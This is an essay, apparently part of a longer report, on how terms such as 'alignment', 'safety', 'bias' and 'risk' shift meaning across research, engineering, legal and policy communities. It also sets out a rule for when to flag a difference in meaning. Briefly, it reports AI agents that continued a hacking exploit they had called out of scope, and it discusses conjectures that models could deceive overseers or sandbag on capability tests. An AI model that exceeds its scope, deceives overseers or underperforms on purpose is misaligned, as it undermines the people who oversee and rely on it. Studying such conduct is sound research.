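Researchers also argue about whose wishes count, and how far to look beyond what a person literally asks for. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recalls five possible targets that the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished in 2020: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose a man asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome. Following his instruction means choosing a ticket with a 20-hour stopover, but he intended a cheap and reasonable trip. His past bookings suggest he would prefer to pay £30 more and fly direct. It may be in his interest to stay at home and rest before an operation, and values such as concern for the climate might count against flying at all.

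Writers often reduce the list to a contrast between intent alignment, where the system tries to do what its user or developer wants, and value alignment, where it acts on what is good or right. The two differ when someone wants something bad. If a landlord asks for an advertisement that subtly discourages families with children, an assistant aligned only with the landlord's intent will write it, and a value-aligned one will decline. Ouyang and colleagues mixed the two. They defined alignment as acting on the user's intention, then counted avoiding harm and bias among the user's "implicit" intentions, although a user like the landlord has no such intention.

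Großmann objects to the word mainly because people sometimes judge misalignment by intentions and sometimes by outcomes. He cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. One of the AI agents described the exploit as "outside intended scope", yet the agents carried on. METR called this a misalignment incident, a usage that would apply even if the attack had done no damage. Other writers call a system misaligned because its use ended badly.

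Großmann illustrates the problem with judging alignment by outcomes by imagining an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Everyone involved would have been delighted. If transformers later did great harm to society, a judgement based on outcomes would make the system misaligned after the fact, and it is unclear how many years one should wait before deciding. People can also revise their account of what they intended, describing almost any bad result afterwards as "unintended". "Misalignment" then explains every failure, and no test can refute it. Großmann would rather follow the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and measure alignment against a target fixed in advance.

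This is good advice for task reliability, but it fits social judiciousness less well. That sense is defined by effects on society, so a strict rule against looking at outcomes would abolish it instead of clarifying it. One could soften the rule and ask which effects the developers should have foreseen. In any case, an inventory can record which usage a document follows. For example, a writer may use "The accident was not a case of misalignment" to mean only that the system did what its specification required, while a reader who judges by outcomes will take it as clearing the system of blame.

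The people who use these senses mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled each author by whether they used keywords from AI safety, AI ethics or both. In the resulting co-author network, 83.1% of links joined people with the same label. Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as one of justice. The divide may be less sharp than the 83.1% figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. Keyword counts are also unreliable when the two communities use the same words with different meanings.

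### The senses of "safety"

| Sense | Users | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm | Safety engineers | Can the verdict change when the same system moves to a new setting? |
| Avoidance of unintended harm | Researchers who separate safety from security | Does a harm drop out if an attacker caused it on purpose? |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Many researchers on advanced AI | Is a biased hiring program somebody else's subject? |
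| Reduction of any harm from AI | Supporters of a broad field | Do a biased hiring program and an engineered plague both count? |

Safety engineers have the oldest of these definitions, and it includes two restrictions that outsiders tend to miss. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain that "harm" traditionally means harm to human health, property or the environment, and that "unacceptable" depends on the industry and the use. For example, a chainsaw can be safe when it has a guard and a trained adult uses it in a forest, but nobody could say whether it is safe in general. An engineer who reads that a language model "is safe" will therefore want to know which use the claim refers to.

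Fearnley and Habli argue that the word has since undergone concept creep. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced that term in 2016 for concepts related to harm. He distinguished vertical creep, in which a concept extends to milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it extends to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning later expanded vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include adults in offices and messages online.

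On this account, "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as a hiring program that disadvantages women, and existential risk. It has also crept vertically, from severe injury and trauma to low mood, loneliness and compulsive scrolling. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology, because a chatbot can flatter or upset millions of people in ways that a boiler cannot, and people needed a word for the result.

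They decline to say whether the change is good on balance. One benefit is that risk managers now look for more kinds of harm. Another is that, with so many harms to consider, the writer of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) has to name the ones it covers. The drawbacks include disputes over what counts as safety. After the UK's AI summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier for companies to present general improvements in a model as progress on safety, a practice critics call "safetywashing".

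The evidence for creep consists of quotations from institutes, researchers and a statute, with no count of how usage changed from year to year. Existential risk is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since killing everyone is the largest possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that writers on existential risk also worry about humanity losing its autonomy. This is fair, but it covers only part of what those writers say.

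A bigger difficulty is that people disagree about which meaning of "AI safety" came first, and so about which way the term has crept. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) writes that for most of the previous decade a small group had used the term for largely theoretical catastrophic risks. On that account, bias was added later. In the same article, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, maintains that the founding work on safe algorithms always had a broad scope and that the UK's institute had tried to narrow it. Engineers, catastrophe researchers and ethicists can therefore each believe that someone else changed the term's meaning. An inventory can list all of their meanings without settling who is right about the history.

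### Arguments over a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this broad definition with two narrower conceptions, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

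One of their arguments is that defining safety to cover only catastrophes splits technical research arbitrarily, because most of that research uses existing models and its methods work on small harms and large ones alike. For example, a language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces instructions for a bomb, which is that its training data contained such things. Limiting the definition to engineering would also exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, which most people consider central to the field.

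Harding and Kirk-Giannini's other argument is practical. Researchers and governments can expect to prevent more harm by choosing projects purely on how much harm each is likely to prevent than by ruling some out in advance. In response to the worry that work on catastrophes would then lose out, they say it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its place if it deserved one.

The practical argument compares an ideal broad field, where everyone ranks projects by merit, with narrow fields that have a built-in restriction. Real institutions with broad mandates may not rank projects by merit, which is what the critics in Albergotti's article fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on extinction risk, wants separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' systems to make fair loans, because they are different problems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of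 Life Institute advises people to name their particular concern, such as "deepfakes". An assistant can follow Aguirre's advice whichever side is right about the field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition determines which research belongs to the field of AI safety, while engineers define what makes a system safe. Under the broad definition, a project can count as AI safety work even if it has never made any system safer. The definition also leaves out some valuable work, including work on legitimate power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on transparency as a value in itself.

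### Aligned systems that are unsafe

Safety engineers also object when people use "alignment" and "safety" interchangeably. Khlaaf argues that value alignment is what engineers call a system requirement, meaning something a system must do to satisfy somebody's needs. Safety concerns the harm a system might cause, even when it meets its requirements perfectly. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car has the system requirement of getting into the right lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a cyclist to reach its lane, forcing the cyclist to brake harder than that, meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

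The objection is very strong against alignment in the task sense. A developer who reports that a model follows instructions 99% of the time has said nothing about what those instructions will be. The objection seems weaker against value alignment and takeover avoidance, because those targets already include avoiding harm. Khlaaf anticipates this and replies that even well-intentioned specifications have unforeseen consequences, so somebody still has to assess the risks. That reply shows that alignment cannot replace a risk assessment, but it doesn't establish Khlaaf's further claim that alignment falls outside safety altogether, since a system that pursues harmful goals is a hazard by any engineer's definition.

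An assistant rewriting a company's report for a regulator could easily make the mistake of replacing "extensive alignment training" with "extensive safety measures". The regulator may then assume that the company has identified hazards and estimated how likely and severe they are.

### Two renamed institutes

In 2025 both the UK and the US removed "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes. On 14 February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier official description of the institute that included biased outputs and systemic discrimination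 among a system's "safety-relevant properties".

In the same press release, the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, says that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, says that its focus has been on security from the start. Kyle (2025) repeated in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects" the focus on risks with security implications. These statements alone don't establish whether the institute's scope shrank or whether, as the officials' account implies, it had never done much about bias and its old description overstated its work.

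"Security" is hardly clearer than the word it replaced. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks on an AI system. They compare the distinction to protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the text can compute a new checksum. Detecting the attacker's change requires a code based on a secret key.

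In the British institute's name, by contrast, "security" seems to mean something like national security and public protection. A criminal can use a chatbot to plan a fraud without attacking the chatbot. A ministerial statement of 24 February, republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2025), also gives the institute the task of studying risks that come "from the models themselves", without any malicious user. Lin and colleagues would classify those risks as safety.

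On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a NIST presentation (2025) describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's plan to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complains of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but promises that the center will still keep AI systems secure for the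 nation.

Both governments kept weapons and cyber-attacks in scope but dropped the word "safety", which had also covered bias. A summary of an institute document from 2024 should therefore keep the old name and scope. If an assistant changes "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute", readers may think the institute still works on bias, which it has publicly set aside.

### The senses of "bias"

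"Bias" originally meant a slant. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, recount that the word came into English through the game of bowls, where it meant the lopsided weight that makes a ball curve. Several technical senses have kept this neutral meaning, but in everyday speech the word is an accusation.

| Sense | Definition | Users | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
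| Estimator bias | The gap between an estimate's long-run average and the true value | Statisticians | Do errors in opposite directions cancel out? |
| Inductive bias | The assumptions that let a system generalise from its training data | Machine-learning researchers | Would removing all of it stop the system from learning? |
| Cognitive bias | A systematic departure from a standard of good reasoning | Psychologists | Is the standard one of logic, probability or evidence? |
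| Social bias | Systematic and unfair treatment or portrayal of a group | Researchers on AI ethics, and the public | Does the claim need a judgement about fairness? |
| Legal discrimination | Treatment, or an effect, that the law forbids | Lawyers and regulators | Could the answer change at a border? |

Statisticians write the bias of an estimator as

Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ,

where θ (theta) is the true value, θ̂ the estimate, and E the average over all the samples that one might have drawn. Suppose someone estimates the variance of a population, a measure of its spread, by taking ten observations and averaging their squared distances from the sample mean. The result will be 10% too low on average, because the sample mean always sits a little closer to the sample than the true mean does. Dividing by nine instead of ten removes the bias.

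Statisticians don't always want to remove bias. An estimate's average squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance, so an unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 has a larger average squared error (9) than an estimate with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 (5). A paper may therefore recommend "accepting some bias" without recommending that anyone be treated unfairly.

Inductive bias is even further from the everyday word, because a learning system needs it. Infinitely many curves pass through any handful of points, and a program that draws a straight line through them has assumed that simple patterns are likelier. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no such bias could only repeat its training examples. If an assistant turns "the network has a strong inductive bias" into "the network is strongly biased", a regulator may open an inquiry into a design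 choice. (Engineers also call the constant that each unit of a neural network adds to its inputs a "bias", so "we removed the biases" may describe a change in the arithmetic.)

Anchoring is a familiar cognitive bias in which people who have just seen a high number give higher estimates of something unrelated. Researchers also apply the idea of cognitive bias to models. For example, a model comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first, which researchers call position bias.

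For social bias, Ghosh and Wilson use a 1996 definition by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, under which computer systems are biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that offers flu vaccines to elderly people before younger adults. It systematically treats age groups differently, but most people would think it fair because the elderly are in more danger. Someone has to judge what is unfair even when the method looks purely technical. Großmann gives the example of a well-known technique for "debiasing" the numerical representations of words. Its designers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", because they considered only the first a harmful stereotype.

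### Ten years of papers on bias

Ghosh and Wilson reviewed how researchers use the word "bias". They searched publications since 2014 from the Association for Computational Linguistics and the FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI conferences, taking only the first 250 search results each for NeurIPS and AAAI. This left 727 papers. After reading the abstracts, they kept 189 that studied bias or harm related to human identity. For each paper, they recorded which biases it studied, whether it defined "bias", whether it distinguished bias from harm, and whether it advised people who build or use AI systems.

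They found that 155 of the 189 papers, or 82%, did not define bias. Of these, 61 gave examples, such as a translation program that renders a female doctor as a man. The other 94 treated bias purely as a score on some measure. Only 34 papers explained in words what they meant by bias. Gender was by far the most common topic, covered in 151 papers, of which 138 treated gender as binary. Just 20 of the 189 papers explained how to put their findings into practice.

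The 82% depends on what counts as a "definition". Many machine-learning researchers would say that a formula is the best kind. Counting the 94 mathematical papers, as many as 128 of the 189, or 68%, defined their term. Ghosh and Wilson's point still holds in a narrower form, since a score doesn't explain why a high value is bad, or for whom, which a reader from another field needs to be told. Their claim that the habit has persisted in recent years is harder to assess, because the abstract puts 94 of the 155 papers in the last five years, the introduction has "74 of these 136", and the findings use 94 for the number of mathematical papers. The review also left out work on position bias and similar topics, so it cannot show how often the different senses of "bias" occur across the field.

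### An unbiased predictor that fails the four-fifths guideline

In an invented example, a company receives 200 job applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A program predicts each applicant's score on a skills test, and the company interviews everyone with a predicted score of at least 70, which is 30 people from group A and 60 from group B. All the applicants later take the test, and the program's errors average exactly zero.

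A statistician can call this predictor unbiased because its predictions are neither too high nor too low on average. An American employment lawyer would instead compare the groups' selection rates. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Here group A's rate is 30% and group B's is 60%, so the ratio is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.8.

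The guideline is a rule of thumb, so failing it doesn't by itself make the program illegal. An employer can try to show that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. This entry, like the one for Article 15, needs a date because enforcement policy changes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without intent to discriminate.

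The zero average could arise in very different ways. The program might underrate everyone in group A by 5 points and overrate everyone in group B by 5. These errors would cancel out across the 200 applicants, but the statistician would find a serious bias by averaging each group's errors separately. Or the errors might average zero within each group too, and the gap in interviews might reflect a gap in test scores. The dispute would then be about whether the test measures what the job requires and why one group does worse on it.

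Conversely, a program that overrates every applicant by 10 points is biased in the statistician's sense, but it satisfies the four-fifths guideline if it selects half of each group.

The company's engineers might write in their report that "the model is unbiased (mean error 0.0)". An assistant preparing a memo for the legal department could shorten this to "the model is unbiased", which repeats the engineers' words but is false in the lawyers' sense of "unbiased". A faithful version would be "The model's predictions are right on average, but it selected applicants from group A at half the rate of group B."

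## Deciding when a difference in meaning needs a flag

A sense inventory can show that two communities use a word differently, but not whether a particular reader needs to know, so an assistant has to judge which occurrences to flag. If it flagged every listed difference, it would attach a note to almost every paragraph of a report on bias, and readers would soon skip the notes.

### Four questions, in order

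Suppose an insurer asks an AI assistant to summarize a paper in which a new training method for a program that reads X-rays "cut risk by 20%". The assistant can work through four questions.

1. **What does the word mean in the source?** A local definition settles this if the paper has one. Otherwise the formulas, units and measurements usually do. This paper reports average loss on a set of test images, so "risk" means expected loss.
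2. **What will the reader assume?** The assistant has to guess from what it knows about the reader's job and purpose. An insurer will probably think of harm to patients, and of how likely and how costly it is.
3. **Would any inference or decision change?** One way to find out is to write the sentence twice, once in each sense, and compare what the reader would do next. An insurer might lower a premium if harm to patients had fallen by 20%, but has no reason to do so because a test score improved.
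4. **Is the difference only verbal?** It is if the people who use the word differently would agree about everything once each had said what they meant. Nobody here disputes the test score, and nobody has claimed anything about patients.

The source comes first because an assistant that starts from the reader is likely to read the reader's meaning into the paper. The third question rules out many possible flags. If a historian of machine learning asked for the same summary, she would conclude only that the new method scored better, which is true, so she wouldn't need a note about patients.

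The answer to the fourth question affects what to write in a flag. Answering "yes" doesn't justify leaving the flag out, because a purely verbal difference can still cost the insurer money.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for the fourth question. He calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that disagreement.

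His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means passing from its front to its side and then its back, because the squirrel always faces him. Distinguishing these two senses ends the argument.

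Senses aren't always this easy to define, so Chalmers proposes a method that needs no definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute had some substance; otherwise, it was probably verbal. For example, two people who argue about whether someone is a murderer will probably still disagree about whether that person used the knife, while two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have no disagreement left.

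An engineer calls the hypothetical classifier robust because it handled blurred pictures well, and a security researcher says it isn't robust because it handled attacked ones badly. If both avoid the word "robust", the engineer says that blurring lowered accuracy by five points, the researcher says that the attack lowered it by ninety, and each accepts the other's statement. Their dispute was only about the word, so a gloss with both figures is all a reader needs. Another pair might use the same words but disagree about whether anyone will ever attack this classifier, and they would still disagree if they avoided the word. Chalmers therefore treats "verbal" as a property of a dispute between particular people, never of a sentence alone.

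Some people who agree on every figure will still ask which property is *really* robustness. Chalmers replies that we can study how a community uses the word, but that nothing else in the subject depends on the answer. This is convincing for ordinary disputes about words but less so for regulation. Chalmers himself makes an exception for words that have consequences of their own, such as those in laws and contracts, and loaded terms like "torture". "High-risk" in the AI Act is one of these, because the label brings legal duties.

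The method can also fail when a language has too few words to restate a dispute. If English had only one moral term, banning it would leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare, but arguments about social bias may come close. After banning "bias", one may have to ban "unfair" and then "wrong", and the parties may run out of words while they still disagree.

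An assistant also usually has only texts and can't question the parties. According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, what a dispute is about depends heavily on the disputants' detailed interests and intentions, which a text may not reveal. An assistant should rarely call a dispute merely verbal, because this is a serious claim. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. The assistant can instead set out both claims in plain words and let the reader see that they are compatible.

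### "Reducing hallucinations improves alignment"

Hallucinations are false statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact. If "alignment" means task reliability, or doing what the developers want, then reducing hallucinations improves alignment almost by definition. If it means takeover avoidance, that claim is open to dispute, because reducing hallucinations may also make a system more capable, and so better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues add that such a system might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. On this view, reducing hallucinations may be undesirable without specific countermeasures.

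When a word has several senses, one version of Chalmers's method gives each sense its own subscript. For example, alignment<sub>1</sub> could mean task reliability and alignment<sub>2</sub> takeover avoidance. A developer and a takeover researcher can both accept that reducing hallucinations improves alignment<sub>1</sub>. They may still disagree about alignment<sub>2</sub>, and they can state that disagreement without using the word "alignment" by asking whether a model that makes up fewer facts will also be better at deceiving its supervisors.

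Even if the developer came to agree that the model would deceive people better, they would still say that reducing hallucinations improves alignment, because they wanted fewer made-up facts. So the original dispute was about what "alignment" means, but it hid a substantive dispute about whether the model would get better at deceiving people. An assistant that only explains the two meanings will be right about the sentence but leave out what a policymaker most needs to hear.

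The evidence on the substantive question is thin, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments. They do mention that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than its GPT-4.5, which complicates the worry. They give this as a case of hallucination rising while performance in areas such as mathematics improves. Truthfulness and general capability therefore don't always improve together, but the comparison doesn't show what happens to a given model when its developers reduce its hallucinations.

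A faithful flag could read: "In the paper, 'alignment' means doing what developers intend. Some researchers who use the word to mean preventing an AI takeover worry that the change described in the paper could also make a model better at deceiving its overseers, but that effect is a conjecture."

Some sentences about alignment need a flag only for certain readers. Jha and colleagues accept that filtering a model's training data may help against both takeover and social harms, with little loss of performance. If a paper on takeover says that filtering "improves alignment", a reader who thinks of social harms will take away a claim that is probably also true, so that reader doesn't need a flag. A developer who takes the sentence to mean that the model will do its tasks better would be mistaken and could need one.

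### Concepts that people go on contesting

Some arguments about words never end, and Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why confusion need not be the cause. He imagined a bowling championship without points or judges. The champions are the team that plays best, but one team's supporters prize speed, another's prize direction, and others prize spin. Each group calls its own team the champions and gives decent reasons, and there is no rule to settle the dispute.

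Gallie listed seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement (1), the achievement must have several parts (2), and people must be able to rank those parts differently (3). What counts as the achievement must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances (4). Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of their criteria (5). All sides must accept the authority of an original example (6), and it must be plausible that their competition helps sustain or develop that example's achievement (7).

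Democracy is one of his cases. Some people think it is mainly a majority's power to choose and remove governments, others equal access to office, and others constant participation by citizens. But they all draw on a common tradition of revolts and reforms, including the French Revolution.

Gallie himself raises the main objection, which is that the teams may be deluded in thinking they play the same game, when one is trying to bowl fast and another is trying to bowl straight. If so, "the champions" names two concepts, and the remedy is to separate them. He added the sixth and seventh conditions to answer this objection, and they help, but they leave a lot to judgement. He concedes that art, another of his cases, has no single original example, and he declines to predict whether rivalry over "democracy" will do more good than harm.

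Most safety terms fail the conditions. The regulator and the researchers who read "robust" differently did not know it, so their case fails the fifth condition. "AI safety" comes closer because people knowingly argue about its scope, but they also disagree about which work founded the field, so it may not meet the sixth. "Unfair bias" is perhaps the best candidate, because many people who dispute what counts as biased hiring look back to the same struggles against discrimination.

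An assistant shouldn't call a word "essentially contested" just because it is hard to define, as that would be an excuse not to find out what the document means by it. The label is useful when no definition would settle the argument over a word, and the summary should then describe the rival uses.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe metalinguistic negotiation, a kind of argument that seems to be only about words but still matters. People use a word in different ways, and each side presses the other to adopt its usage. For example, two cooks taste the same chili and agree about how hot it is, but one says "That chili is spicy!" and the other says it isn't. They care which word they use because everyone in a kitchen stops adding spice once they agree to call the food spicy.

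People can also negotiate how to use a word that already has a fixed meaning. Plunkett and Sundell take one example from a sports radio debate, in which everyone knew the racehorse Secretariat's record but disagreed about whether he belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. A graver example is whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker uses the United Nations definition, which covers any severe suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other uses a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Each says something true by their own definition, but they disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

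Arguments about the scope of "AI safety" are often about more than the meaning of the term. If a foundation has promised its money to AI safety, the outcome of the argument may decide whether a project on biased lending gets any of it. An assistant that tells the foundation "the two sides simply mean different things by 'safety'" has applied only half of the test, because it hasn't checked whether they would still disagree without using the word. They would still disagree about who should get the money.

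The main objection is that this account misdescribes what people think they are doing. *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2022) defends the older view that the parties to a real moral or legal dispute share a meaning. Someone who denies that waterboarding is torture may change their mind on learning what it does to people, and will feel that they have corrected a mistake about torture rather than adopted a new definition. In a later restatement, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell stress that they don't have to prove that any particular dispute is a negotiation, only that a genuine disagreement doesn't by itself show that the parties share a meaning.

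Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. She imagines a bad art critic who falls for a painter and starts to call her work beautiful. His motives for using the word this way have nothing to do with beauty. A company that wants "safety" to cover every improvement to its product could likewise have motives that have nothing to do with safety.

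An assistant doesn't have to decide which theory is right, because the disagreement is real under both. It should report what depends on how the word is defined, and present the claim the way the writer does. If an author argues that safety, properly understood, requires attention to bias, an assistant that writes "the author proposes a new definition of safety" has changed the meaning of the claim.

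### Four ways to handle a difference

| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the term and add a gloss | The reader must match the summary with the source or a law | "The classifier is robust, meaning that it labels 70% of pictures correctly after an attacker makes tiny changes to them." |
| Replace the term with a precise phrase | The reader needs the claim and has no use for the word | "The program's average error score on test X-rays fell by 20%." |
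| Ask the user | The assistant can't work out the sense or the purpose, and the possible answers lead to different texts | "Will you use this summary to set a premium or to compare training methods?" |
| Report the disagreement and who holds each side | A real dispute survives when the word goes | The flag on hallucinations above |

A precise phrase requires the least attention from the reader and often makes a flag unnecessary, but the reader can no longer trace the claim. A lawyer who searches the original paper for "average error score" may find nothing. A gloss is better in that case, and also when the term is inside a quotation, because an assistant can't replace a quoted word.

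A question interrupts the user and helps only if the user knows the answer. Someone who wants a summary because the paper is too technical can't tell the assistant which sense of "risk" it uses, but knows what the summary is for. The assistant should therefore ask about the purpose and work out for itself what the paper means by "risk".

### A threshold for flagging

An assistant is rarely certain that a difference matters, so it needs a rule for doubtful cases. Let p be the probability that a difference is consequential, meaning that the reader would assume another sense and would infer or decide something different as a result. Let b be the benefit of a flag in that case, and c the cost of a false flag, in distraction and lost patience. Leaving the flag out counts as zero. The expected value of flagging is then

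pb − (1 − p)c.

This is positive when pb > (1 − p)c. Adding pc to both sides gives p(b + c) > c, so the assistant should flag when

p > c / (b + c).

If a useful flag is worth 3 and a false one costs 1, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%.

The probability p is the product of the answers to the procedure's second and third questions. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the insurer will read "risk" as harm to patients, and a 50% chance that this reading would affect a decision. Then p is 30%, which is high enough for a flag. If the chance of affecting a decision were 30%, p would be 18% and the assistant should leave the flag out.

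Only the ratio of b to c affects the threshold, so one can set it by asking how many false flags a reader would put up with to get one useful flag. An answer of three gives 25%. For a hospital about to install the X-ray program, the answer might be 19, which lowers the threshold to 5%. For someone reading out of curiosity it might be one, which raises it to 50%. (Developers can use the same ratio to set rewards when they train a model to flag.)

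A low threshold produces many false flags. Among flags with a p of exactly 25%, three in four will be false, and the one useful flag will only just make up for the false ones.

The formula holds only if the flag names the right senses. Suppose that when a difference matters, the flag is right 80% of the time, and a wrong flag does as much harm as a right one does good. The benefit then falls from 3 to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, and the threshold rises to 1/2.8, or about 36%. An assistant this unsure what the source means may do better to quote the passage.

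### Too many flags, and false balance

The more an assistant flags, the stronger its case for each flag has to be, because readers may tire and skip some of them. If they look at only half of the flags, the average benefit falls from 3 to 1.5. The notes still clutter the page, so c stays at 1 and the threshold rises to 1/2.5, or 40%.

Repeated flags are the easiest excess to avoid. If a paper uses "robust" twelve times in one sense, an assistant that judges each use separately might attach twelve identical notes. But after the first note, the reader probably has the right sense in mind and is less likely to misread the other eleven. A later use needs a new flag only if the sense changes or the reader is likely to have skipped the first one.

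An assistant can create false balance when it reports a disagreement. It can invent the disagreement, for example by writing "Experts disagree about whether the classifier is robust" when the experts accept all the same figures. It can also give two sides equal standing when their evidence or support is unequal, or describe a dispute about facts as a difference in values.

Jha and colleagues argue that disputes over alignment are partly factual. Some prominent researchers take the danger of an AI takeover seriously, while others have called it "ridiculously overblown". Since almost nobody wants a takeover, Jha and colleagues reason, people who prefer another ideal of alignment must find a takeover implausible. This doesn't quite follow, because someone could think a takeover is a real possibility and still work on bias, either because it is already causing harm or because they know how to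 reduce it. Still, the argument is a good reason for a summary to say who doubts what, and on what grounds, rather than only that the two sides "have different priorities".

In the hallucination example, a company may have measured a large drop in made-up facts, while the link to deception remains a conjecture. The summary should mention both without presenting them as findings of equal weight.

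## What existing studies show about how often models change meaning

A search of research papers published since 2025 found none that measures how often AI assistants silently change the meaning of safety terms when they rewrite a text for another community. Such a measurement may exist elsewhere.

The rate of silent sense change would be the share of divergent uses of a term in which the assistant doesn't make the intended sense clear. A use is divergent if the term's sense in the source differs from the one the reader's community would assume. For example, if an assistant's summary of a machine-learning paper for a regulator keeps ten divergent uses and makes the intended sense clear in three, the rate is 70%.

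Researchers have measured several related kinds of change, including shifts in confidence, scope and factual accuracy. They mostly count departures from the source. This works for confidence, because copying a sentence exactly preserves its level of confidence, but not for sense, because the same words can mean something different to a new reader. A model could therefore score well in most of the studies below and still have a high rate of silent sense change.

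*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) examines a closely related problem, the harm that can follow when a model settles the meaning of a contested term, as when an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to look for library books that depicted "sex acts". The paper classifies these harms but doesn't measure how often models change a term's meaning.

### Rewriting for another research community

Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) ran the study closest in design, *Research Borderlands*. They collected 81,178 papers from 11 communities within computer science, such as computer vision and education, and prompted five models to adapt introductions from each community for each of the others. They used two samples of 11,000 introductions and collected five responses from each model, which produced 550,000 rewrites.

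The researchers measured vocabulary by scoring each word on how much more often it appears in the target community's papers than chance would predict, then averaging the scores over the introduction. The rewrites almost always scored higher than the originals, so the models had some knowledge of each community's vocabulary. Other features changed in the same direction regardless of the target community. Human-written introductions in machine learning average 695 words, compared with about 602 in the other communities, so an adaptation for machine learning should usually get longer. Instead, one of the GPT models cut an average of 364 words per introduction in a random sample. The rewrites also mentioned fewer tables and figures and were harder to read.

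Bhatt and colleagues didn't test whether the adapted introductions still made the same claims. Their vocabulary score rises when a model swaps in a word from the target community, whether or not the new word means the same as the old one. One researcher they interviewed likened "mental models" in cognitive science to "folk theories" in research on human–computer interaction. A model that exchanged these terms would score higher even in a passage where the difference mattered. Words that every community uses, like "bias", would hardly affect the score, though they are the most likely to mislead. The communities studied also didn't include regulators or philosophers, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier.

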